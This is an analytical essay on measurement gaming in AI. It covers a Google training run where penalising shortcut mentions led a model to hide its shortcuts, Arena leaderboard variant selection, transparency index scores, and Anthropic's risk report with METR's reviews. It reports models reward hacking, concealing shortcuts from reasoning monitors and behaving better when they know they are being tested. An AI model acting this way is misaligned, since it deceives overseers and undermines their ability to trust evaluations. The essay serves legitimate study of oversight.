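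*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a Google model's written reasoning, so training penalised mentions of shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from the longer report that Google published with its new model. They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

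The table shows what this would mean for a model that began with 100 shortcuts, if the 26% rise applies to their number.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%, compared with 61% for the vocabulary. Someone who tracked the vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse. The reasoning was still useful as a warning, since nearly two thirds of the shortcuts appeared in it, but it had become a poor guide to how many there were.

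To see why this can happen, suppose a successful shortcut earns 10 points but loses 6 if the reasoning mentions it. The shortcut then scores 4 if mentioned and 10 if not, while an honest attempt that fails scores 0. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it favours leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning over mentioning it, and favours honest work only when that work succeeds.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise, because models often learn more shortcuts as training continues, even without such a penalty. Google compared only two small runs, so the percentages may be quite different for a larger model or a different penalty.

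Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covered the exposure of reasoning to grading in its August 2026 risk report, and Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says in a heading that this happened "quite a lot".

### What this means for a rule that judges explanations

Dragan and Popa give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A regulator cannot copy that policy completely. If a lender's refusal letters show that it counts applicants' ethnicity against them, the regulator has to act, and other lenders will notice that the candid lender got into trouble.

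A regulator can, however, choose what to punish. Suppose it fined lenders whenever a letter named an applicant's postcode. Some lenders would stop using postcodes, but others would keep using them and leave them out of the letters. If the regulator instead tested the lending decisions and fined lenders that relied on postcodes, those lenders would be fined whatever their letters said. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, and a regulator would need the same kind of access to decisions.

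A regulator can also penalise an explanation for being wrong, as Regulation B in effect does by requiring lenders to give their actual reasons. Google's run instead punished the model for revealing a shortcut, whether or not its account was accurate. Penalising wrong explanations works only if someone can establish the real reasons independently. Otherwise the regulator will end up judging lenders' letters by how acceptable they sound.

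The analogy with a lender is weaker in one respect, because a model in training has no legal duty to be truthful and no employees who might object or report it. A lender that deliberately left out its main reason for a decision would be breaking the law and would need its staff to go along. Google's result shows the direction of the pressure, but not how many firms would yield to it.

### Private tests before a public ranking

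Many people judge language models by their position on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores. If one model's score is D points above another's, it should win this share of their contests, ignoring ties:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points only 52%.

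Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could see every variant's score and publish only the best, just as the developer who builds 20 hiring tools can keep the one that looks fairest.

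To find out how much choosing between scores could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is well within chance. A developer that could choose would naturally publish the higher score, and with that margin of error, keeping the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, a gap slightly bigger than chance alone would usually produce.

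The paper also simulated larger numbers of variants but reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread, and that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users vote.

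Luck could plausibly explain Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average. New votes would correct this overestimate.

New votes do not help if the chosen variant really pleases Arena's voters more but is no better at anything else. Arena says that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best one. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that "best" here means best at pleasing Arena's voters. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. The table shows how often each version beat one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and what each version scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice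 test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard score more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which is consistent with distortion. But a model could become much better at answering open-ended questions without learning more facts, so MMLU is not an ideal independent measure. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge, so it does not show how human voters would have voted.

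Familiarity with the site's prompts could still be an advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena has its own reputation to defend.

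Llama 4 is a clearer case. Meta gave Arena an "experimental" version that differed from the public release. Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version to the site. Meta acted like the employer that gives its auditor a special copy of the hiring tool, although it did put "experimental" in the version's name.

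Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Arena did not address cherry-picking in its first reply to the paper. Arena had stressed that it published scores only for models the public could use. That policy prevents a developer from advertising the score of a model it never releases, but the developer can still try 27 variants and release the one that scores highest.

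Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. It marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must also confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. These rules address scores inflated by luck and, for models offered early, versions that differ from the public release, but developers can still select the variant that voters like best.

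An outsider cannot correct for this selection without knowing how many variants a developer tried, as *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out. The paper also suggests that rankings are often too uncertain for the selection to matter. On a different leaderboard, only three of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically clear even before any correction. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adds that sorting models by score favours lucky ones even if every developer submits a single model and tests it once. A buyer should therefore give little weight to whether a model ranks third or fourth, and an official comparing two hiring tools' published impact ratios should be equally careful.

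### Scores for transparency

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public, such as where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how they monitor use of the model.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
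| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The average score rose in the second edition partly because the method changed. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, whereas for the second they asked developers to submit reports. These reports included enough previously unpublished information to answer about 17 questions per developer on average. The index probably caused much of this real gain in disclosure. But the average score covered only developers that agreed to take part, and reluctant firms could decline.

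The fall in the third edition is also hard to interpret, because the researchers revised the questions and added companies that disclose little. Neither average is therefore a simple measure of the trend. Individual companies' scores are a slightly better guide. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between the second and third editions, and Meta released Llama 4 without the kind of technical report it had published for earlier models. New companies in the sample cannot explain that fall, though harder questions may explain part of it. IBM scored 95, so a company could still answer nearly all of them.

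Developers' scores did not keep rising, as they should have if developers had been gaming the index. Most developers seem to have decided that a good score was not worth the effort, since the index has no legal force and customers rarely choose a model for its openness. A law would make low scores more damaging and gaming the index more tempting. The index gives credit for publishing an answer and does not establish that the answer is true, so a developer could raise its score with vague or flattering statements. A high score also does not show that a model is safe, because a company may describe a dangerous model thoroughly.

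### A safety report and the material withheld from it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that the company's models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they act against the company's intentions. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if these judgments were wrong.

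Part of such an argument rests on how models behave in tests. In a small, tentative experiment described in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when it was also told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. If a model can also recognise a test without being told, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, as with Volkswagen's engine software.

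METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the report's conclusion could become false once the models improve, even if the tests and safeguards look the same.

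METR read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to judge that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is unusually direct evidence about selective disclosure, because an independent reviewer saw both versions. It does not show why Anthropic left the examples out. A company can have good reasons to keep details of its monitoring secret, and the public version may look better than the full one even if no one intended that.

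The terms of the review also limit its value as evidence. METR relied solely on the internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they made minor changes after its comments, but none to their conclusions. A harsher review might have been a stronger test of Anthropic's restraint. By comparison, plants in Gujarat could replace an auditor they disliked but had no formal right to suppress the report.

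METR obtained better terms for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that speed up AI research. This time Anthropic supplied extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove confidential material, but METR could state whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The sharper disagreement in the second review may not be due to the wider access, because the two reviews covered different subjects.

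Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and the August report includes an update to it. Readers comparing successive reports therefore have to check for changes in the threshold as well as in the models. New York City, by contrast, chose the formula that employers there must use to calculate their impact ratios.

Standard measures would make such reports easier to compare, but they might also give developers something to train towards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies already report results on alignment benchmarks, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. A published list of official tests would make it easier to train models to game those tests, deliberately or not. Keeping some tests private would help, as long as the developer did not also use them to choose between versions of a model.

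California's law allows developers to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with access to both versions could make the same comparison METR made, without needing the developer's permission to publish the result.
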